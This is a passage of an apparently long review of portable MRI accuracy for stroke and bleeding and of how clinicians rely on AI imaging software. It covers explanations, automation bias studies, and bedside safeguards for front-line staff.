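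That is a large difference, and random assignment makes it more convincing. But the main measure was when the scan started, not when the patient got a correct diagnosis or treatment. Everyone in the portable group was also due for a conventional scan, so the trial can't show what would happen if doctors sent patients home after a normal portable scan. The researchers found critical problems on 17.8% of portable scans, including four strokes, but their conference abstract doesn't report sensitivity.

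According to the trial's abstract, patients might have saved 6.35 hours in the emergency department if doctors had relied on the portable scan. HospiMedica, reporting the company's announcement, instead presents this figure as the difference in waiting time for a scan. A registry entry for Yale University's *Portable Rapid Imaging for Medical Emergencies*, which planned for 300 patients, lists Hyperfine as a collaborating sponsor.

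### Automated measurement and non-specialist users

Software can already outline brain structures on low-field scans, but much of this work is research on groups of patients, where individual errors partly average out. Sorby-Adams and colleagues used the program SynthSeg to outline brain regions so they could check how even the signal was. The program also predicts how well its outlines overlap with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers accepted scans that scored above 0.7 for the upper part of the brain but required only a score above 0.1 for the brainstem and cerebellum, which suggests that automated measurements of those two regions can be very poor.

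Bleed volumes measured on portable MRI can be good on average but far off for an individual patient. Mazurek and colleagues had a trained person outline each bleed by hand. The volumes correlated strongly with those from conventional scans, but on one sequence, individual measurements ranged from about 12 mL too low to 8 mL too high, while the median bleed was under 6 mL. Software that copied the hand-drawn outlines perfectly would have the same errors.

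*Current role of portable MRI in diagnosis of acute neurological conditions* gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 96% for midline shift, in which swelling or blood pushes the centre of the brain to one side. Enlargement of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers, should also be easier to recognise than a small stroke, because it changes the shape of a large part of the image. Both conditions may be better first targets for automated reading.

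Juan Eugenio Iglesias, who develops AI for low-field MRI and is one of Sorby-Adams's co-authors, still sees reliable automated reading as a goal. In the Martinos Center's *Rewriting the Rules of Imaging*, he wishes for "fully reliable, automated triage-level interpretation at the bedside" for problems such as stroke and bleeding. He says the main obstacle is a shortage of real low-field scans for training AI. Developers can't easily make up for it by degrading hospital scans, because low-field images have their own contrast and faults.

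Several projects in Africa have used these scanners or developed software for them, mainly for children. *Feasibility, image quality, and analytic usability of mobile 64 mT ultra-low-field MRI* describes brain scans of infants aged 3 and 12 months in southern Malawi that were good enough to interpret and to measure several structures. *Ultra‐Low‐Field Paediatric MRI in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries* (Baljer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that researchers in London and Cape Town developed to sharpen children's scans. These projects show that a scanner can work where conventional MRI is unavailable, but not that a district hospital could use one when treating an adult with a stroke.

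Non-specialists have taken portable MRI scans successfully. Hyperfine (2026) reports in a press release that clinic staff without MRI qualifications ran the scanner in neurology offices, in a study of 125 outpatients. But independent neuroradiologists read the images. In 92% of cases, their readings matched conventional MRI on whether there was any abnormality. The patients had problems such as headache and dementia, not emergencies.

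No nurse or general doctor read the scans in any of these stroke or bleeding studies, with or without AI. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to hospitals that can get an expert reading quickly, perhaps from someone off-site. A front-line doctor who reads the scan alone can't assume the same accuracy.

### A suspected stroke

Suppose a 70-year-old man wakes at 7 a.m. with a weak right arm and slurred speech. He was well when he went to bed at 11 p.m. The small hospital near his home has a portable MRI scanner, but the nearest CT scanner is an hour away. A nurse takes an MRI scan, and a stroke specialist reads it remotely.

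If the specialist sees a bright area on DWI in the part of the brain that controls the right arm, an ischaemic stroke is very likely. At the accuracy found in the 66-patient study, a positive scan would be right at least 95% of the time if half or more of such patients had an ischaemic stroke and the rest had mimics. That supports an urgent transfer to a stroke unit. The scan does not show whether a large artery is blocked by a clot that a specialist might be able to pull out. Sorby-Adams and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed artery imaging for low-field scanners, so he needs another test for that.

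If the scan looks normal, he may still have had a stroke. Sorby-Adams and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 50% of people who come to an emergency department with a suspected stroke actually have a mimic, another condition that resembles a stroke. The table shows how often a negative scan would be wrong at each end of that range, excluding bleeding.

| | One-direction DWI, 66-patient study | Three-direction DWI |
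|---|---|---|
| 50% have a mimic | 25% | 5% |
| 20% have a mimic | 57% | 17% |

The second column assumes a sensitivity of 95%. If it were 71.5%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the figures would be 22% and 53%, little better than with the older sequence. A sudden weak arm and slurred speech are strong evidence of a stroke, and a normal scan of this kind can't outweigh them. Borkar and colleagues similarly conclude that low-field MRI is better at confirming a stroke than at ruling one out.

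The time of onset is also uncertain. His stroke could have begun at any time in the past eight hours, and doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs within about 4.5 hours of onset. A second sequence, FLAIR, can help. A stroke normally takes hours to show up on it, so a lesion visible on DWI but not on FLAIR is probably recent.

Hyperfine promotes this comparison as a "tissue clock", but it is not very accurate on the portable scanner. In a study that Borkar and colleagues cite, it correctly identified 60% of patients scanned within 4.5 hours and 82% of those scanned later, so nearly one in five of the later patients wrongly appeared to have had a recent stroke. This could happen simply because a weak scanner fails to show an older lesion on FLAIR.

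Clinicians also have to rule out bleeding before giving the patient the drug, and the ischaemic stroke studies can't help with that. Sorby-Adams and colleagues excluded patients whose CT showed bleeding, so their 100% specificity doesn't show whether readers would have recognised it.

Mazurek and colleagues tested how well specialists could detect brain bleeds on portable MRI. Two neuroradiologists read 144 examinations, and a third reader reviewed the 52 they disagreed on. Together they detected 45 of 56 bleeds (80.4%) and correctly identified 85 of the 88 examinations without a bleed (96.6%). They found 44 of the 50 bleeds in the upper part of the brain but, judging by the counts, only one of the six in the brainstem and cerebellum. Newer software may have helped, since sensitivity rose from 73% in the first half of the study to 85% in the second, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

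Blood also changes appearance on MRI as it ages, and only 13 of the 94 stroke patients were scanned within a day of the stroke. On FLAIR, 22 of 54 bleeds appeared as a uniformly bright patch. An ischaemic stroke can look the same, so a reader could notice the abnormality but mistake a bleed for an ischaemic stroke.

If 15 out of every 100 patients with a suspected stroke have a brain bleed, readers with the accuracy reported in Mazurek would miss three of the bleeds and correctly clear about 82 of the 85 patients without one. About one in 29 cleared patients would have a bleed, and the drug could kill some of them.

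Borkar and colleagues cite a more promising study, which used a 0.23-tesla scanner and a sequence designed to show blood. Its readers correctly distinguished 30 patients with bleeding from 30 with ischaemic stroke, all within 24 hours of onset. But with only 30 bleeds, a method that detected every one could still miss more than one in ten in wider use, and the scanner's magnet was more than three times as strong. The portable scan is not enough to rule out bleeding in the man in this example, so he needs a CT before anyone gives him a clot-dissolving drug. If the portable scan would delay his transfer, the hospital should send him without it.

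## Understanding what the software reports

An expert usually reads portable MRI scans, but much ultrasound software gives its result directly to the person holding the probe. If that person can't read the scan, they can judge the result only by what the screen shows and what they know about the patient. Developers can present the same result as a number, a range, a score, a coloured image or a set of similar cases, or have the software withhold it, and this choice affects how much the user can learn.

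### What each kind of output tells the user

A bare number, such as "ejection fraction 38%", is easy to understand and to copy into a record, but a nurse who sees only that number can't tell how large the error is likely to be. EchoNet-Dynamic's average error on outside data was six percentage points. If the software's average error is the same and its errors follow a bell curve, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true value is above the 40% threshold.

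When software reports a range, the user needs to know how often the true value falls inside it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested software that dates a pregnancy from one image of the fetal head and gives a range of about two weeks, such as 18–20 weeks. The researchers divided pregnancy into 13 fixed intervals and the software picks one, so the range is equally wide whether the image is clear or doubtful, and it is not a margin of error. If the true age always fell inside the chosen interval, the error measured from the interval's midpoint would rarely exceed a week. The average error was 9.4 days, so the true age must sometimes have been well outside the interval.

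A confidence score can also mislead when a condition is rarer in the clinic than in the collection of scans used to test the software. Suppose the software reports "90% confident", and such results were right nine times out of ten in a test collection where half the scans showed the condition. In a clinic where only 4% of patients have the condition, a patient with the same score would have about a 27% chance of having it. Users can't correct for this difference without knowing how common the condition was in the test collection.

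A heat map colours the parts of the image that most influenced the software's result, but it doesn't show which feature mattered or why. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* gives the example of software that looks for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, in M-mode images, which plot movement along a single line over time. A lung that slides normally produces a grainy pattern below its surface, called the seashore sign, while one that isn't sliding produces straight lines, called the barcode sign. Someone who knows these signs can check whether the colours cover the right area, but someone who doesn't may find a bright patch over a rib shadow just as convincing.

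A doctor who knows the signs can still misread what the software highlights. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a doctor who finds a relevant feature in the highlighted area will assume the software used it, when it may have used something else nearby. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heat-map methods produce pictures that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain.

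Chaudhary and colleagues combined heat maps with a graph of the software's confidence throughout the clip, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Analysis for Pleural Effusion Detection on Thoracic Ultrasound*. If such a graph showed that the software detected fluid for only part of the clip, a nurse would have a good reason to scan again. She still couldn't tell whether the fluid had moved out of view as the patient breathed or the software had misread a few frames.

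Software can also show past images that resemble the current one, with their known diagnoses or ages. This is closer to how clinicians learn, but a beginner may miss an important difference that an expert would see. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that example-based explanations often led non-experts to rely more on a prediction, even when it was wrong. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features in the patient's own image than with comparisons to typical cases.

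A clearly worded "no result" is the easiest output to understand because it requires no knowledge of anatomy, but users may treat it as a negative result. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers withheld some of the AI's potentially harmful predictions and told the clinicians that it had abstained. This reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment that the patient needed. The researchers assumed that the system could identify potentially harmful predictions, but real software will sometimes withhold a correct result or display a wrong one.

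### Do explanations help people who use ultrasound?

Nicolson and colleagues recruited nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK. Each estimated gestational age from 65 images of fetal heads, in three stages at least a day apart. In the first stage they had only the images. In the second they also saw the software's two-week range, and in the third they saw an explanation as well. The explanation, summarized in the instructions as "this looks like that", used heat maps to match parts of the image to parts of earlier images of known age.

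| | Image only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the software's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions reduced the average error by a third. The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues list the change for each of the ten participants, and a paired comparison of these changes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. Some of the improvement could come from practice, because everyone did the stages in the same order.

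Participants became slightly but significantly more confident at each stage, while their trust in the software did not change significantly after they saw the explanations. They became less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their own practice. On a five-point scale, the average score fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 afterwards.

Results varied widely between people. With explanations, six participants' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four participants' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. The person whose error rose the most had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA". Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the software because of the explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including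 age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, so a clinic couldn't use this result to decide which staff should see explanations.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people follow software at the right times. Nicolson and colleagues measured this by comparing the software's estimate with the participant's own estimate from the first stage. Suppose a fetus is really at 30 weeks and a sonographer's unaided estimate is 26. If the software estimates 29, it is closer to the truth, so moving towards it counts as appropriate reliance and keeping 26 counts as under-reliance. If the software estimates 24, moving towards it counts as over-reliance and keeping 26 is appropriate.

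By this measure, participants behaved appropriately for about two-thirds of the images, and explanations made no significant difference. When they had explanations, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

The measure counts moving from 26 weeks to 26 weeks and one day as relying on the software just as much as accepting its estimate entirely. A high score also doesn't prove good judgement. If the software is better than its users in 80% of cases, someone who always follows it will score 80%, higher than these participants scored. Finally, the calculation needs the user's unaided estimate, which a midwife who has done a blind sweep may not have. Researchers would then have to measure her reliance in another way, such as by whether she repeats a doubtful scan or asks for a second opinion.

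### Would it be better just to follow the software?

On average, the participants' attempts to improve on the software made the estimates less accurate. The software's own error was 9.4 days, about five days less than the participants' error with its help and explanations.

But the software probably made a few very large errors. The standard deviation of its errors was 14.4 days, but it would have been about 7 if the errors had followed a bell curve with the same average error. Clinicians who followed the software every time would get the best average result of the options tested, but would occasionally accept an estimate that was wrong by several weeks. One participant noticed that the software was sometimes "completely off". A sonographer has a fair chance of spotting an error that large, because a fetal head at 16 weeks looks very different from one at 30. A front-line clinician would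 need some other check, such as a tape measurement or the date from an earlier scan.

The participants were ultrasound professionals, and seven of the ten scanned pregnant women every day. But the task was unfamiliar, because they normally date a pregnancy by biometry and nobody trains to estimate gestational age by eye. This makes the study somewhat more relevant to novices. But sonographers know what a fetal brain looks like and could tell when a highlighted area made no sense. One complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". A midwife without that knowledge might not have noticed. The results also don't show how well blind-sweep software performs, since it uses video and has been much more accurate.

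### Evidence from other kinds of imaging

The following studies provide only indirect evidence, because none of their participants were front-line clinicians using ultrasound or portable MRI. But the studies were larger than Nicolson and colleagues' study or tested situations that it did not.

Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with its diagnosis and 73.2% when it also named and outlined the features behind the diagnosis. The last increase was not significant, but the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the software and confidence in their own answers. Clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations, compared with 63% when they didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the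 explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

The software also displayed its level of certainty, but this had no effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. Clinicians were slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the software's certainty was low (7.69, compared with 7.82), so they may have noticed the information without changing their opinion of the result. However, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment with 72 people whose trust rose with the software's confidence score. Still, developers can't assume that displaying "low confidence" will make clinicians more careful.

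The most encouraging result for non-specialists comes from X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave written diagnostic advice to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Arrows pointing to the problem raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' smaller gain was not statistically significant.

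However, all the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a doctor's diagnosis as accurate if it agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore showed that arrows made doctors more likely to accept advice, which improves care only when the advice is right. Gaube and colleagues say that doctors in their earlier study, which used the same cases, often failed to reject wrong advice, and they warn that explanations could encourage over-reliance. Over-reliance may also explain why Chanda and colleagues, whose software was sometimes wrong, found the opposite pattern, with less experienced clinicians gaining more from the plain diagnosis than from the explained one.

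*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested how wrong AI advice affects clinicians' diagnoses. Clinicians in 13 American states each reviewed nine written cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Predictions and explanations from a standard model raised their accuracy by 4.4% compared with no AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and adding explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations showed the flaw by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If clinicians who treat such patients didn't recognise the problem, someone with no imaging training is unlikely to.

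Explanations seem to help more when experts can check them against what they already know. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancers had spread. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves and made one wrong for each radiologist. Heat maps helped the radiologists notice when the software had misidentified or missed a tumour. Decision trees, which set out the rules leading to a result, helped them find errors in the reasoning. Plots of the patterns the software had supposedly learned could also reveal faulty reasoning, but the radiologists often blamed a poor explanation instead of recognising that the software was wrong.

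Only one of the ten radiologists changed a staging decision after seeing an explanation. The study mainly measured their willingness to adopt the software, which rose with every type of explanation. But all ten are among the paper's authors, so their ratings are weak evidence of what other radiologists would think.

Most research on the subject has similar limitations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the second increase was not significant. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports two randomised experiments that support heat maps. In one, factory workers looked for defective products, and in the other,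 radiologists looked for lung lesions. In both, people who saw a score with a heat map did better than people who saw only the score. The factory workers and radiologists were experienced at their tasks, so they could judge for themselves whether the highlighted spot showed a defect or lesion.

### Explanation or validation?

Many researchers and regulators want AI to explain its results before clinicians rely on it. Their main argument is that clinicians are responsible for the patient and can't take responsibility for a result they can't question. An explanation might also expose a network that has learned the wrong thing, such as the skin-cancer software Chanda and colleagues mention, which responds to rulers and surgical marks in the photographs. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability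 in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, 88% of whom said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report.

Ghassemi and colleagues argue instead that careful testing on new patients at other hospitals is a more direct way to make sure that software is reliable. Doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work, even when they don't know exactly how those drugs work. One of Nicolson's participants agreed, writing that proof of accuracy "is as much explanation as I need to use it confidently". Wagner and Schlippe's survey also supports this view. Half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses despite the explanations, so doctors who want an explanation can't necessarily use it to catch an error.

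The case for showing explanations to users without imaging training is weak. An explanation protects a patient only if the user can recognise a bad one, which takes the knowledge the software is supposed to replace. It may also do harm, since a coloured image can make a wrong result look more scientific. The exception is an explanation the user can check without interpreting the scan. For example, if the software reports fluid at the base of the left lung, a nurse can listen to the chest there, and if it reports three B-lines in one zone, she can learn to count them.

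Validation is the better assurance for front-line staff because it doesn't depend on their knowledge of imaging. But its figures apply only to patients like those in the study, and a midwife can't always tell whether her patient is like them. A model can also have high overall accuracy but fail in a small group of patients. A study of Jabbour's biased model might have missed the bias if it hadn't reported results for patients over 80 separately.

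The two approaches work better together if different people use them. Developers and specialists can use explanations to look for faults such as the bone-density one before the software reaches a clinic, and a specialist reviewing a scan can use the heat map to find the relevant area. The nurse or midwife needs the validation results in a form that applies to her patient. The AI Act's wording arguably allows for this, since a plainly stated margin of error helps someone interpret a result correctly without explaining how the software works.

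### What the screen should state

An output for front-line staff should give the finding, how uncertain it is, whether the images were adequate, what the software did not assess and what to do next. It should express uncertainty in units staff already use, such as days of pregnancy. The examples below are invented, and the pregnancy-dating example assumes an average error of 4.2 days.

| | Lung scan | Pregnancy dating |
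|---|---|---|
| Finding | B-lines at the front of both lungs. Fluid or scarring can cause these. | 20 weeks 0 days |
| Uncertainty | In clinics like this one, about 7 in 10 positive results are right. | The true age is probably between 18 weeks 4 days and 21 weeks 3 days. |
| Image adequacy | 6 of 8 zones were readable. | All six sweeps were readable. |
| Not assessed | The lower side of each lung, and the heart. There may be fluid in the areas not scanned. | Number of babies, anomalies, placenta and the baby's position. |
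| Next step | Scan the two missing zones again. If this fails, record them as "no result" and arrange another test. | Write down the estimate, its range, the method and today's date. |

Showing the finding improved accuracy in Nicolson's and Chanda's studies, and for the non-expert clinicians in Vietnam who used lung software. The automatically recorded clips in Trost's study are good evidence that software can judge image quality. But none of these studies tested whether users rely less on a result when the screen warns them about poor images.

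The rest of this advice is based on reasoning. Nicolson and colleagues did not compare a range with a single number, and Chanda and colleagues tested the software's certainty about a diagnosis, not a margin of error in days. A midwife may take more notice of "18 weeks 4 days to 21 weeks 3 days" than of "low confidence", because she can see whether the range crosses a cut-off, but this is a guess. The case for listing what the software did not assess rests partly on the respiratory experiment, where clinicians undertreated patients when the AI abstained. The experiment did not test whether different wording would prevent this. Having the software suggest a next step is also untested, and a wrong suggestion could be worse than none.

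Testing these parts would not be difficult. But *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found only two that showed users an explanation and none that checked whether clinicians understood it. The pilot in Zambia already asks women if they understood their result, and researchers could do the same with midwives. They could show each midwife a clear result, a result whose range crosses a treatment cut-off, and a refusal, then ask what she would tell the woman and what she would do next. If many midwives took the refusal to mean that the pregnancy was normal, the developers would need to change the wording before anyone used it with patients.

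## Catching wrong results

A clearly worded result can still be wrong, and the person holding the probe will catch the error only if there is some sign of it. The table sorts errors by who could notice them.

| Error | Example | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | A blurred clip, or a sweep with the probe off the skin | The user, or software that checks image quality |
| Wrong view | A clear slice that misses the tip of the heart, so a weak heart seems to pump well | Someone trained to recognise the view |
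| Wrong patient group | A pregnancy-dating tool used on a woman carrying twins | A user who knows the tool's limits and can check the patient against them |
| Conflict with bedside signs | "No fluid in the lungs" for a man with swollen legs who has gained 5 kg | The clinician treating him |
| Silent error | 31 weeks for a woman who is really at 33, from six good sweeps | Nobody, without a second test |

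A sonographer sees that the tip of the heart is missing from an image, while a nurse new to scanning sees a clear picture and a normal ejection fraction. When scanning moves from specialists to front-line clinicians, they will therefore miss some errors that a specialist would have caught, even if the software makes no more mistakes than before.

### What readers do with wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence should raise doubt. Researchers usually measure it by showing people wrong output and comparing their answers with those they give when the output is correct or when they have no output.

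In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The researchers chose 28 cases in which the program had made real errors (14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms) and 32 that it had got right. On the cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program, or from ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six.

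The program's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. In the cases where it wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the program, compared with 21% unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise makers to focus on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

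Both changes could also have occurred because readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The design can't exclude this because everyone read without AI first. Eye tracking gives some support to automation bias, because readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the program had missed a cancer (0.44, compared with 0.47). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

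*Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers did plant errors. The paper was still in revision at a journal in April 2026, so its figures may change. Fourteen clinicians each read 125 X-rays of newborns (1,750 readings in all), looking for free air in the abdomen, a surgical emergency. They read 41 unaided, 40 with a reliable model, and 44 with a model the researchers had deliberately trained on wrong labels.

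Trainee radiologists accepted 52.0% of the reliable model's own wrong suggestions, compared with 20.0% for paediatric radiologists. The trainees accepted only 18% of planted errors (22 of 120). The 52.0% is 13 of 25 readings, which fits five trainees looking at the same five X-rays.

Lee concludes that a reliable model makes trainees complacent. A simpler explanation is that a well-trained model tends to fail on X-rays that are also hard for people, while the faulty model failed on easy ones too. Each X-ray always came with the same model, so the study can't separate the two explanations. The groups differed more clearly when the faulty model gave a wrong all-clear. The specialists overruled it in all 54 readings, but the trainees accepted it in five of 30.

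Nobody seems to have run an experiment in point-of-care ultrasound that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI output while they were scanning. Elnaeem searched the literature up to July 2026 and found none. The nearest evidence comes from saved ultrasound images and from errors the software made on its own.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American physicians to look for eight abnormal findings in 750 still images of fetuses, once unaided and once with software from Sonio, which employs some of the authors. The physicians went along with the software 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm, although the article gives conflicting figures for how often they rejected false alarms.

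Clinicians who agree with a wrong output may have made the same mistake without it. These physicians missed 46% of abnormalities when they worked without AI, so they would probably have missed many of the abnormalities the software missed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant.

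In the fetal study, the false alarms are better evidence that the software swayed the physicians, because they wrongly flagged only 19% of normal images on their own. Even if it caused some new errors, the software helped them overall, raising their sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5%.

Readers followed wrong output much less often in a study of software that looks for cleft lip and palate before birth. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three junior radiologists followed an average of 9.8% of the software's errors. The percentages are consistent with a total of just 17 errors, of which one radiologist followed one and the others followed two each. The rate may be low because the software mostly mistook healthy lips for clefts in blurred images, and a radiologist can see the blur.

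### What carries over to front-line clinicians

Everyone in these studies had some ability to read the images. We can judge what would happen with less-trained users by looking at how the effect changes with experience.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans with a right or wrong estimate of cancer risk. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly and how often the residents chose the right next step.

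| | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents, early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The least experienced readers lost the most accuracy in both experiments. The advanced residents lost almost none, perhaps because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and these residents knew enough to notice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior readers also gain the most from correct output, so they have the best reason to use the software even though its mistakes can mislead them most.

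The pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) has the participants who most resemble front-line clinicians. Of the 68 people who took part online, 59 said they were registered nurses. Each participant judged AI recommendations for 21 short written cases, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones, even though they lost points for accepting wrong ones and learned after every case whether the AI had been right. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones.

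These percentages probably understate the problem for users who can't read the scan at all. The mammography readers formed their own view of each image, even if they sometimes abandoned it. A midwife who has done a blind sweep has nothing to check the AI's result against. If she accepts a wrong date, that isn't automation bias, because she had no evidence that should have made her doubt it. A service should assume that users will accept nearly all silent errors.

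Unlike people reading saved images, front-line clinicians have the patient in the room, so they can listen to the chest, ask about weight gain and scan again. But Elnaeem notes that live scanning adds time pressure and mental load, which may make people more likely to accept what the screen shows.

Automated ECG readings are an older example of a machine interpreting a test at the bedside. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians rejected most of the errors, but doctors learn to read ECGs. A nurse who has never learned to read a lung scan would probably reject fewer wrong readings.

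### Does training in AI help?

A natural response is to teach users how AI fails. The best available test of this is indirect because it used a chatbot and written cases rather than scans. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

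Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. All 44 physicians had 20 hours of training, which didn't prevent the flawed recommendations from lowering their scores, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

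Scepticism about AI may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was. Explanations are not a dependable check, as the experiment with Jabbour's biased model showed.

Knowledge of the task itself seems more protective, judging by the advanced residents. The most useful lessons for a front-line clinician may be which patients the particular tool suits, which bedside signs should agree with each result, and what to do when they don't. Nobody has compared these lessons with general AI training, but they are shorter than a 20-hour course and give the clinician signs to check each result against.

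### Safeguards at the bedside

It is easiest to stop a wrong result before the software produces it. A quality gate blocks poor images, and abstention means the software gives no result when it can't assess an image. A gate could block images like Zhang's, in which the lips were blurred. The software that Morisset and colleagues tested could return "can't be analyzed" for only two of the eight findings. For the other six, it had to return "suspected" or "not suspected", however poor the image was. A buyer should ask for which findings the software can withhold a result.

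Rejecting poor images leads to more repeat scans and more patients without a result, as with the rejected sweeps in Chicago and Nairobi. An image-quality gate also doesn't catch clear images from patients outside the group the tool is meant for. Clinicians can catch some of these cases with a short checklist, for example by confirming that the pregnancy is within the tool's range.

Before looking at the AI's output, the clinician should write down what they expect, such as "heart failure likely", so that they and anyone who later reviews the case can see any disagreement with the AI. This takes less than a minute, but it only works if the software hides its result until the clinician has finished writing. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* suggests that writing down an answer first won't stop people from changing a correct one. Participants read X-rays and answered before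 they saw any AI feedback. After the feedback, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

The clinic then needs a rule for disagreement, so that a nurse doesn't have to decide each time whether to trust herself or the screen. Most importantly, the rule should require another test before a negative scan overrides a strong clinical suspicion. Of the 23 patients in whom the Hungarian general practitioners dropped their suspicion of heart failure after scanning, six had the condition. Another test would have given those six a second chance of a correct diagnosis, but 17 people without heart failure would also have been tested. The extra test would not have helped the three patients whose heart failure the doctors did not suspect either before or after the scan.

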